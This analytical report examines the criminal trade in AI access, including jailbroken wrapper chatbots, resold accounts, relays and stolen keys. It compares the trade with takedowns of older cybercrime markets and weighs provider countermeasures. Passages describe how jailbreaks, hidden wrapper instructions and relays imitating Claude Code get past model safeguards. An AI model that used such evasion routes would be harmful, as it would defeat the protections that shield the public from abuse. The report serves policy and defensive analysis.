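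Forum members were sometimes very interested in specialised criminal chatbots, but they rarely described getting practical use from them. Much of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Members discussed WormGPT by name in bursts of fewer than 25 threads, in a sample that averages about 2,600 threads a month up to December 2025. Some posted chats to show that a bot would discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Others complained that it couldn't produce working code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these products successfully. One group of developers who had left the market told the forum that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better.

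The researchers compare this interest to other things newcomers do to feel like hackers, such as buying equipment and guides they don't need. Someone with that motive might well pay for a month of WormGPT but has little reason to renew.

Discussion later shifted towards jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024, members increasingly complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. If a jailbreak lasts five days, a wrapper's seller needs six of them to provide one month of service. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add useful friction, even though people keep getting around them. However, the reported lifetimes are for jailbreaks discussed on forums, where a provider's staff can also read them, so a seller who keeps a jailbreak private might use it for longer.

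From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Much of this requires no jailbreak, because code that sorts customer records is the same for legal and illegal businesses. Forum members began discussing the resale of OpenAI credit a few months after ChatGPT's release, around the time WormGPT appeared, so the account trade is about as old as the trade in criminal chatbots. Sophos has also seen more forum members since January trying to hire people who can use AI for them.

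### How much the forums miss

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, but not invitation-only groups or private deals. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some activity may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube, and forum members complain that their communities are ageing and losing users. Some of the fall in discussion of criminal chatbots could therefore reflect the decline of the forums. That decline can't explain the whole fall, because threads about Claude rose rapidly on the same forums in early 2026.

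Hughes and colleagues reply that if members of closed groups had found a product that worked, tutorials, add-ons and imitations would probably have reached the open forums, as happened with earlier criminal tools. They found little of the sort. This is a good argument about tools that criminals have to learn to use, but it is less convincing for a chatbot with its own checkout page. ThreatDown found several malicious AI services with pricing pages and login buttons that appeared in Google searches, so customers can find them without a forum and may not need a tutorial.

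### Counting posts, advertisements and customers

Security companies describe rapid growth, but most of their figures count posts. Group-IB (2026) reports that the number of new dark web threads mentioning AI rose by 371 per cent between 2019 and 2025. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT made AI a common topic in late 2022, so a rise to less than five times the original level is not very surprising. Replies rose by 1,199 per cent, according to the company's press release. Group-IB calls this a ten-fold increase, but it is a rise to 13 times the original number. The company counted only 251 posts about criminal chatbots and the exploitation of language models.

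A report by the security firm KELA, covered by SiliconANGLE (2025), found that mentions of malicious AI tools rose by 200 per cent during 2024. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of such tools decline in the same year. Both could be right, because KELA also monitors Telegram channels and counts mentions, whereas Hughes and colleagues count threads. A seller who posts the same advertisement every day produces 365 mentions in a year, even if nobody replies.

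BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) is closer to the academic findings. The company studied more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and emphasises attempts to get around the restrictions on public models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) draws on a very large collection of forum and chat messages, but its headline measures for the first half of the year are also counts of mentions and advertisements.

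The figure closest to a count of listings is the security company Halcyon's count of posts about AI tools. According to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), Halcyon searched Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, and found 38 such posts in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. This 39-fold rise could mean that many new sellers had arrived, that a few had automated their advertising, or that Halcyon had started watching busier channels. Knowing how many different sellers wrote the posts would help distinguish between these explanations.

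Customer counts are rare. *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*, a news summary, reports Group-IB's finding that several sellers of self-hosted criminal models had more than 1,000 users between them. At the prices Group-IB gives, $30 to $200 a month, the sellers would together take in $30,000 to $200,000 a month if there were 1,000 users and all of them paid. Poison Claude, which sold cheap access to an ordinary model, had almost as many users by itself.

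Rapid7 insists that demand for criminal AI is real but doesn't say how many buyers there are. It also says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. Together, the reports are good evidence that criminals talk about AI far more than they used to and fairly good evidence that sellers advertise more, but none shows that sales of jailbroken chatbots have grown.

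### Repeat custom

A seller who charges by the month depends on customers coming back. Say that a subscription costs $60, that a share *r* of customers renew each month, and that the seller survives each month with probability *s*. A customer can renew only if the seller is still there, so the expected revenue from each new customer is:

60 / (1 − *rs*)

With the closure rates used above, *s* is about 0.95 without provider action and 0.86 with it.

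| Customers who renew each month | Revenue without provider action | Revenue with provider action |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $84 | $81 |
| 80% | $251 | $193 |
| 95% | $623 | $329 |

If most customers subscribe out of curiosity and then leave, the model provider's actions have almost no effect on how much a seller earns from each one. The seller also gains little by staying in business for long and has little reason to rebuild after losing access to a model. Many sellers would then quit early even if providers did nothing, so a wrapper's disappearance is weak evidence that a provider closed it.

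Relay customers probably renew more often, because developers need tokens every working day. In this example, provider action cuts expected revenue per customer by almost half for a relay whose customers nearly all renew, so the relay has good reason to pay for spare accounts and other suppliers. Nobody seems to have published renewal rates for either kind of seller.

Account sellers may also get repeat business when providers ban accounts, because customers come back to buy replacements unless the seller has promised them for free. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that people on the dark web bought Netflix accounts in batches of up to ten, and thought this was probably because stolen accounts stop working so soon.

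## What takedowns did to older cybercrime markets

When police close a booter, some customers find another the same evening, some wait for it to reopen and some lose interest. If markets for jailbroken AI access work the same way, trade should dip after a closure and then recover. Studies of the older markets show how deep that dip usually is and how long it lasts.

### Displacement and deterrence

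Displacement is the movement of trade after an intervention. Customers may go to another seller, or a whole community may move, for example from a forum to Telegram. People may change their methods. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) describes street dealers who responded to crackdowns by using mobile phones to deal with people they trusted. Trade may also stop for a month and resume when the police have moved on. Deterrence means that people give up the trade, or never enter it, because they fear the consequences.

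Suppose police close several booters that together handled 1,000 orders a week, and rival booters then gain 700 orders a week. The displacement rate is 700 / 1,000, or 70 per cent. The closures deterred at most the remaining 300 orders a week, and probably fewer, since some customers may have moved to a private channel that nobody counts or learned to launch attacks themselves.

This calculation assumes that the rivals' orders would otherwise have stayed the same. If those orders were already growing, some of the 700 would have come anyway. If the takedown coincided with a seasonal slump, the rivals took in more displaced customers than their totals show.

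| Change rivals would have seen anyway | Orders displaced | Orders lost overall |
|---|---|---|
| +200 | 500 (50%) | 500 |
| None | 700 (70%) | 300 |
| −200 | 900 (90%) | 100 |

The observed numbers are the same in every row, but the takedown removed five times as many orders in the top row as in the bottom one. Researchers therefore need more than a before-and-after count. They also need to estimate what would have happened without the takedown, usually from the market's earlier trend and seasonal pattern or from a similar market that the police left alone.

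### Booters from 2016 to 2019

Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, which send large replies to small requests. Researchers can run decoy servers that appear to have this fault and count the attacks that try to use them. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses five years of these records, along with the running totals that booters display on their own websites.

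They fitted a model to the weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and the time of year, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below its predictions. They found five, each beginning close to a widely reported event. The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its length.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent to stopping all attacks for |
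|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

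By this measure, the most effective event was the removal of the Hack Forums section where booters advertised. The forum's owner removed it after a phone call with an FBI agent, without any seizure. But the 13 weeks that followed also include an international operation in December 2016, in which police arrested 34 people and cautioned 101, so the removal may not explain the whole effect.

The events of late 2018 are even harder to separate. The eight weeks after the Mirai sentencing run almost exactly up to the FBI's seizures, so attacks were already far below the trend when the FBI acted. Collier and colleagues also chose the periods to test after seeing where the dips were, which makes a chance match with some event more likely. They are cautious about cause and effect and conclude that court cases have no consistent impact. For instance, the sentencing of another booter operator in April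 2017 matches none of the five dips.

Differences between countries make it more believable that takedowns caused the changes in attacks. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but rose by 146 per cent in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Attacks in France, which has its own large French-language booter market, did not change significantly after the FBI's seizures.

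In those seizures, the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the attacks that booters reported. Some smaller booters got more customers than they could handle and stopped working properly. The reported total began growing again in March, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly resume under a new domain. Collier and colleagues think Kopp's team measured a smaller reduction because its few months of data could not account for seasonal effects.

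Police advertising had a different effect. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show warnings to people in the UK who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets, which had risen throughout 2017, stopped rising during the campaign. Attacks on American targets had followed a similar pattern before the campaign, but they kept growing, slightly faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after the adverts ended.

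Comparison with the trend in the United States makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but it covers only one pair of countries and relies on most attackers choosing targets in their own country. The adverts stopped growth in attacks without reducing the existing level, so they probably deterred new customers more than regular ones. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

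### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had also hit in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* and found little success, although some of the researchers had helped the police rank the targets and so had some reason to hope for it.

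| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on total attacks | Significant, up to six weeks | None detectable |

Most of the returning booters used almost the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. But few of their customers followed. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the reopened ones settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 per cent, although these rounded figures work out to 75 to 80.

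The team measured attacks after the first wave using four separate sources: two networks of decoy servers (Hopscotch and AmpPot), the security company Netscout, and the booters' own published totals. The last column below converts the coefficients of the team's statistical models into percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Raw fall | Fall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
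| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout (attacks of the type booters favour) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Adjusting for trend and season shrinks the fall in every source and roughly halves it in the Netscout data. The same models also show a fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, of 37 per cent in the Hopscotch data and 18 per cent in the Netscout data, though no significant dip in the other two sources. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

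They describe the six-week effect as lasting about as long as the one in 2018, but Collier and colleagues had found that the 2018 effect lasted at least ten weeks. The larger operation, which seized more than three times as many domains in its first wave, seems to have had the shorter effect.

Attacks recovered within six weeks even though the reopened sites stayed very quiet. New booters could have taken over the customers, or the remaining customers may have been the heaviest users. Two large booters that together reported more than half of all attacks also survived both waves. Displacement was probably high when measured in attacks and much lower when measured in people. About three quarters of the IP addresses that visited a seized site visited only one, so many casual customers may not have known where else to go.

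As part of the operation, the NCA also set up fake booters that let visitors register and then showed them a warning. These sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but members of Hack Forums began warning each other about them, and Vu and colleagues saw the old belief that using a booter is legal far less often. The operators of two of the 23 booters that never came back announced that they were giving up. The rest closed without an announcement.

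### Dark web markets

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several dark web markets in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2, Hydra and Cloud-Nine. They left two large ones, Agora and Evolution, untouched. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed dealers' names across all five markets and used customer feedback to estimate sales.

Only 6 per cent of the dealers who had sold exclusively on the closed markets appeared on Agora or Evolution within four weeks, and 8 per cent within twelve. Yet total sales fell for only about nine weeks before rising to roughly twice their earlier level, and prices did not increase. Counting dealers' names therefore suggests almost no displacement, but judging by sales, the surviving markets seem to have more than replaced what the closed ones had sold.

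Dealers reopening under new names may be part of the explanation, but the researchers had no way to detect this. New dealers also joined, and sales had been growing before the operation, so some of the later increase would have happened anyway. The data came from an independent researcher's irregular copies of the markets' pages. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni thought these copies were too patchy for the kind of statistical model that the booter researchers used.

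They also noticed that a quarter of dealers who sold only on the untouched markets had stopped selling four weeks later, and took this as a sign that fear had spread. Some of this must have been ordinary turnover, since most dealer accounts are short-lived. By week twelve, several of the missing dealers had returned and 19 per cent were absent.

A market's own administrators can disrupt online drug sales more than police do. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked seller names on 39 markets from 2013 to 2015. The number of names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police takedown, and by 910 after Evolution's administrators closed their own market.

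*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) studied 24 unexpected market closures using Bitcoin payments, which a dealer can't hide just by changing a username. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, 85 per cent of the regular users one would expect to see were trading on another market. On average, two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one that already had the most trade.

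The median user who moved to another market after a closure had exchanged about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the median user who didn't move. A closure can therefore remove many people from the market while barely affecting its sales.

The nine-day average across 24 closures is much shorter than the nine-week slump after Operation Onymous, but an average can hide one long slump, and more of the markets in that study had ended in exit scams than in police raids. The two studies also used different measures, since one followed payments on 31 markets and the other counted feedback on five. The Bitcoin figures depend on how software from Chainalysis, a tracing company where several of the researchers worked, groups addresses by user.

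### When police run the market

In Operation Bayonet, in the summer of 2017, the FBI and Dutch police tried to make it risky for users of a closed market to move to another. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, in early July without announcing it. Many users fled to a rival, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, reading messages that users thought were encrypted and collecting addresses. On 20 July, they closed it and announced what they had done.

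van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked up the history of all 220 sellers who joined the forum of a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. Half had come from AlphaBay, 2 per cent from Hansa and 8 per cent from both. The other 40 per cent had no traceable past. (The paper's text attributes 40 per cent to AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 migrants both support 50.) Two thirds of the migrants kept the same username and encryption key, and the rest changed one or both.

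Sellers from AlphaBay arrived soon after it closed. After the announcement about Hansa, their numbers levelled off and the number of sellers with no known history rose. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. A seller who changes identity loses a reputation that may have taken years to build.

This is plausible but hard to prove, because a seller who successfully starts again looks exactly like a beginner. Real beginners may also have wanted to fill the gap left by AlphaBay's closure. The tiny number of arrivals from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks, since Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay. The study also ends within weeks of the operation, so it can't show whether the sellers rebuilt their reputations.

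### LockBit after Operation Cronos

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. LockBit, the most widely used ransomware of 2022, is a service in which a central group supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos seized LockBit's servers and gained access to its internal systems, but the service was back online within about a week.

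LockBit's quick return also gave a misleading impression of recovery. *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* monitored the website where the group names its victims. After restoring its services, LockBit added fewer new victims for a sustained period, kept fewer backup servers and waited longer for payments. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that the group's revenue fell by almost 80 per cent, although it remained active throughout 2024.

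None of this measures how much crime moved to other groups. Affiliates can work for another ransomware group, and a victim who would have paid LockBit may pay that group instead. A year after the operation, Paul Foster of the NCA told Computer Weekly that ransomware attacks had levelled off after growing rapidly. He partly credited other police operations and better awareness among potential victims, and expected attacks to rise again unless the operations continued.

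Tom Meurs, who worked alongside Dutch police cyber teams for four years for his doctorate, found that the teams' interventions disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they targeted. According to Computer Weekly, the groups that carried on usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims.

### Why the results differ

How quickly a service recovers from a takedown depends heavily on how easily someone can copy it. A booter needs only a website, attack capacity and some code, and the code for many booters has leaked, so an operator with a spare domain can reopen within hours. A ransomware group takes longer to recover because it has to persuade experienced criminals to work for it after police have been inside its systems. A dark web market is also hard to build from nothing, but its users can move to a large rival if one is already open.

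A market is more fragile when its sellers share suppliers. When police seized Webstresser, several smaller booters also disappeared, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. After the 2022 seizures, ten booters accounted for 97 per cent of the automated requests still arriving at the seized domains. Closing a supplier can therefore interrupt resellers the police didn't know about, until those resellers find another supplier.

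A takedown's effect on trust depends on what people believe happened. After an ordinary seizure, a seller can tell customers that the police took the website and give them the new address. Sellers who had seen what happened at Hansa had to consider whether the police also ran the next market. The FBI's silence about AlphaBay helped lead people to Hansa, and the later announcement gave them reason to suspect every other market.

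Warnings can also help operators. By May 2023, booter operators knew that the FBI could seize domains registered with American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second, and operators got new domains working faster than after the first.

The effects of repeated takedowns therefore don't necessarily accumulate. The first wave had already driven out the less committed booter operators, so the second mostly hit people who had shown that they would come back. Uren (2025), in *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*, is more optimistic about repeated operations. He cites the Endgame campaign, in which police targeted services that many criminals share, such as one for testing malware. Targeting a different part of the supply chain each time may work better than seizing the same websites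 twice.

### Are takedowns futile?

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that closing dark web markets is an ineffective way to enforce drug laws, and the quick migration that ElBahrawy and colleagues measured supports this conclusion. Vu and colleagues accept that booters are resilient but argue that constant interference makes such services harder to find, trust and run. They say it would be a real success if only skilled people could launch attacks.

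The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, separate the effect on one group, such as LockBit's lost revenue, from the effect on the whole ecosystem. The NCA considers a criminal organisation disrupted if it is "unable to operate at usual levels of activity", according to The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware*. A booter that loses three days of business would meet that definition, even if all its customers went elsewhere.

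The sceptics have the stronger case on total volume. A takedown that cuts attacks by a third for six weeks prevents about 4 per cent of a year's attacks. Keeping attacks down by a third all year would take eight or nine such operations, and the second wave of booter seizures suggests that not all of them would work. Police may still think a takedown worthwhile if it reduces attacks over Christmas, when many victims are at home playing games.

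There is stronger evidence that friction from takedowns reduces the number of people involved. Half of the booters seized in 2022 never returned, and those that did lost most of their visitors. The dark web users who dropped out after closures were mostly small traders. After PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, the business probably stayed profitable.

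These studies measure the effect of one more police operation when criminals already expect some enforcement, so they can't show how large the markets would be if police never acted. Customers also differ between markets. Someone who wants to knock an opponent out of an online game may give up after one dead link, while a regular drug buyer has more reason to keep looking. In the booter studies, the longest effects came from making the services harder to find or less inviting to newcomers. Attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks after the Hack Forums section closed, and British attacks stopped growing for seven or eight months around the time of the police adverts.

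## What a model provider can see and shut off

Police who want to stop booters have to find each one and seize its website, whereas wrappers, stolen accounts and relays all send their customers' requests to the same few model providers. On this view, the comparison with older criminal markets fails because Anthropic or OpenAI could stop hundreds of resellers by refusing their requests, which doesn't require a warrant.

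Resellers use the same endpoints as honest customers, so a provider can't close an endpoint to everyone. It has to work out which requests come from resellers and cut off only those. How much this hurts a reseller depends on how quickly and cheaply it can get another account.

Criminals have depended on legitimate companies before, and researchers have measured three such cases in detail.

### Twitter accounts

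Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, studied merchants who registered Twitter accounts in bulk and sold them to spammers. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, at a median price of 4 cents. The merchants delivered 70 per cent of orders within a day. To get past Twitter's checks, the merchants used hijacked computers around the world, disposable email addresses and services that solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

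This is the clearest case of dependence on one provider, because Twitter spammers could use only Twitter's endpoints. The researchers used their purchases to learn how each merchant's software named accounts and filled in the registration form, then searched a year of registrations for the same patterns. Twitter suspended several million accounts, an estimated 95 per cent of those the 27 merchants had registered.

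The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90 per cent of them. One merchant wrote that he and every other seller had lost all their stock. Two weeks later, only 54 per cent of a new batch of 6,879 accounts were already suspended on arrival, and prices had barely changed. At 4 cents an account, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid 40 cents for each working account just after the suspensions and about 9 cents two weeks later.

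Twitter had not yet built the new detection method into its registration process, so the recovery shows how little a single mass ban achieves. Continuous detection might have worked better.

### Rented servers

Bulletproof hosting businesses rent servers to customers whom they knowingly allow to break the rules. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed the database of one such business, MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. MaxiDed had no network of its own. Most of the servers it offered for abuse came from outside merchants, who rented them from ordinary hosting companies and listed them on MaxiDed's site with the kinds of abuse allowed on each.

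The merchants used 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these hosted half of the servers sold for abuse, but if those fifteen had cut them off, the merchants could have moved to any of the others. Customers bought only about a fifth of the server packages that allowed abuse, so the merchants also had plenty of unsold supply.

Any host could have switched off a server at any time. In practice, hosts ended between 15 and 23 per cent of leases early, depending on the type of abuse that MaxiDed permitted. Customers had paid in advance and got no refund, so they bore the loss. Those with the riskiest packages typically rented for only a month at a time and lost a median of six days when a host cut them off. A seller of AI access who promises free replacements takes on the risk that MaxiDed passed to its customers.

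MaxiDed made a profit of only about $280,000, before wages, on $3.4 million in revenue over seven years, though its owners also took about $400,000 worth of servers for another business without paying. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Many relays also have thin margins, so a model provider may be able to put some of them out of business without catching most of their accounts.

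### Card payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the businesses that used spam to sell medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They collected almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the websites' domains and servers, and placed more than 100 orders. They got payment details for 76 of these orders, which went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised.

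A spammer could replace a domain name for about a dollar and a server almost as cheaply. Opening a new merchant account, which a business needs to take card payments, took days or weeks, and few banks wanted spammers as customers. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

The researchers thought pressure on the banks would work, and brand owners soon tried it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years while brand owners reported the programmes' merchant accounts to the card networks. A reported account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The seller could also lose money the bank held back to cover refunds, often more than $1 million.

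| What happened to the seller's next payment | Account closed without a complaint | Account closed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful payment | 18% | 21% |

Overall, complaints more often made sellers change banks than stopped them from selling. They did far more damage to sellers of pirated software, because one manufacturer complained about every seller and then about each new account the sellers opened. Two software programmes survived for a while by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds to complain, although a participant on a Russian forum reported within weeks that all of the programmes had closed.

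Pharmacies adapted more successfully. By mid-2012, nearly 70 per cent of their payments carried a false description, such as groceries or cosmetics. Some also demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out investigators making test purchases, but this drove away real customers. One member of a programme said he was completing only about a tenth of his orders. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment processors working for counterfeiters later built systems to detect test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

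Twitter had far more control over its merchants than any one bank had over the spammers. Yet the merchants recovered from its ban in weeks, while the complaints about pirated software largely closed that trade. The biggest difference was how easily accounts could be replaced. A new Twitter account cost a few cents, while a new merchant account might take a large sum of money and weeks of work. A few companies control access to the best AI models, much as a few banks handled the spammers' payments. But a relay's software can switch to a spare account immediately, so in this respect the AI trade is more like the trade in Twitter accounts.

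### Reading the orders

A model provider receives the full text of every request and writes the answer, so its software can identify a request for a phishing email before the email is delivered. By comparison, a hosting company often hears about abuse only when somebody complains, and a bank sees the amount of a payment and a code for the type of shop.

Wrappers are especially exposed because they add the same hidden instructions to every customer's message. Once a provider recognises those instructions, it can search for other accounts that send them, including those of sellers who copied the jailbreak. The seller can write new instructions, but they must still jailbreak the model.

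Reading requests is much less useful against relays, because a request to fix a program looks the same whether the customer paid Anthropic or a reseller.

Detection software also makes mistakes, and these add up when nearly all customers are honest. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's million accounts send criminal requests, and its software flags 90 per cent of those 10,000.

| Honest accounts that the software flags | Criminal accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
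|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a provider might refuse a suspicious request immediately and take longer to ban the account. An honest customer loses only one answer when a request is mistakenly refused, but a mistaken ban may cut off a tool that a whole business relies on. Security researchers are particularly likely to be wrongly refused or banned, because they have legitimate reasons to ask about malware. The delay in banning accounts gives a seller more time to use each one.

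Twitter's mass suspension was very accurate by comparison. Only 0.08 per cent of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged that 93 per cent of those appeals came from fraudsters. Thomas and colleagues estimate that more than 99.99 per cent of the suspensions were correct. That estimate misses honest users who never appealed, but even a much higher error rate would have been tolerable. Their method worked well because they had bought many accounts from each merchant. A model provider could do the same with resold AI accounts, though the accounts would cost more.

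### Linking accounts and banning them

Accounts that look innocent separately may share a payment card, an internet address or an unusual pattern of use. Okta reports that Anthropic developed a way to detect abuse linked to Asian time zones, but that Anthropic said it would remove this check because it had found other methods. Time zones are a crude signal because China, for example, shares its time zone with Singapore and Western Australia, where Anthropic does business, so the check could also make customers there look suspicious.

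A provider can also check which program sent a request. An anonymous blog post, *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), describes relays that bought flat-rate Claude subscriptions and imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the post, Anthropic added a cryptographic check on 9 January 2026 that other programs couldn't pass, and two large relays, PackyCode and AnyRouter, lost 60 to 80 per cent of their revenue. Leaked code briefly let relays back in that March, and Anthropic responded by charging separately for requests from outside programs.

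If those figures are right, this check did more damage than Twitter's mass ban, at least to the relays that depended on subscriptions. But the post gives no source for the figures. It also says that Zhang and colleagues audited 17 relays, when they tested only three. And it says this kind of resale is effectively dead, although Qian was still describing shared subscriptions after April. The check probably hurt relays, but by how much is uncertain. It would also have inconvenienced honest subscribers who used another company's program with their own account.

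The same post repeats Anthropic's accusation from February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used around 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. The accounts made about 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. Anthropic evidently linked thousands of accounts, but only after Claude had answered millions of requests.

When a provider bans an account that a reseller registered, the reseller loses any remaining credit and has to replace the account. Revoking a stolen key is more awkward because the victim is also using it. If a shop's customer service chatbot runs on that key, the chatbot stops working until the shop installs a new one. A provider might reasonably contact the owner first, but the thief can keep spending while the provider waits for a reply.

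Okta recommends two measures, both of which it sells. The first is to replace permanent keys with temporary ones. A customer's software would use a secret to request a key that soon expires, so a thief who copied only the key couldn't use or resell it for long. Honest customers would have to change their software, and a thief who stole the secret could still request new keys. The second is to require passkeys, which are sign-in credentials tied to a device. Okta says it has never seen a fraudulent registration campaign use them, but this is limited evidence that requiring them would stop fraud, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys on services that don't require them.

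### The identity checks of April 2026

Okta said the identity checks that Anthropic introduced in April covered some new accounts and were run by a company called Persona. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, confirms most of this. Users have to show a physical document, not a scan or screenshot, and may also have to take a selfie. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the help page, shows that the earlier one was dated 13 April 2026.

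Okta's description is slightly off, because Anthropic doesn't limit the checks to new accounts. It says it may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. A reseller can therefore lose an account it has already sold. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face a check.

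The checks also leave a large gap because they don't apply to corporate clients or API users, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a summary from June. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* likewise describes a policy for the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. The checks can therefore hinder someone who splits subscriptions or sells chat logins, but they do little about stolen API keys. They also don't cover the Amazon accounts that Poison Claude says it uses, because those customers register with Amazon.

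Anthropic may be narrowing this gap. What seems to be a later version of its help page adds checks on organisations, which must give a legal name, address and registration number. These checks also apply only to "a few use cases".

The Twitter study suggests that such checks raise prices without ending the trade. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Merchants offered Facebook accounts for 10 cents each, or for 45 cents to $1.50 if they had passed a phone check. Thomas and colleagues did not have permission to buy the Facebook accounts, so they could not rule out that some of those offers were scams.

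A higher account price hurts a reseller more when the account doesn't last long. Suppose an identity check adds $20 to the price of an account. If the account lasts 60 days, the check costs the reseller 33 cents a day. If the provider bans the account after three days, the check costs $6.67 a day, half the $13.33 that a split subscription earned in the earlier example. Identity checks and fast bans therefore work much better together than either does alone.

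The checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. Anthropic says verification usually takes less than five minutes and that the company doesn't train models on the data, but users still have to let Persona store a copy of their passport and a picture of their face. Anyone without an acceptable document may lose access to some features.

### Changing the product while it is on sale

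A model provider can alter what a wrapper sells at any time, whereas a hosting company can't make a customer's malware less effective and a bank can't change what is in a counterfeit pill. The shared-endpoint argument is strongest on this point, because training the model to resist a jailbreak affects every seller who relies on that jailbreak, without the provider having to find any of them.

Forum members complain that jailbreaks are short-lived, which is some evidence that providers regularly block them. Each time, the seller has to find a new one. The model may also start refusing some harmless requests from honest customers. Blocking jailbreaks barely affects relays and account sellers who offer only ordinary access.

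Retiring a model ended three of the services from 2023, but it also forces every honest business that uses the model to move to another one and test its software again. A provider would hardly do this just to get rid of a few resellers.

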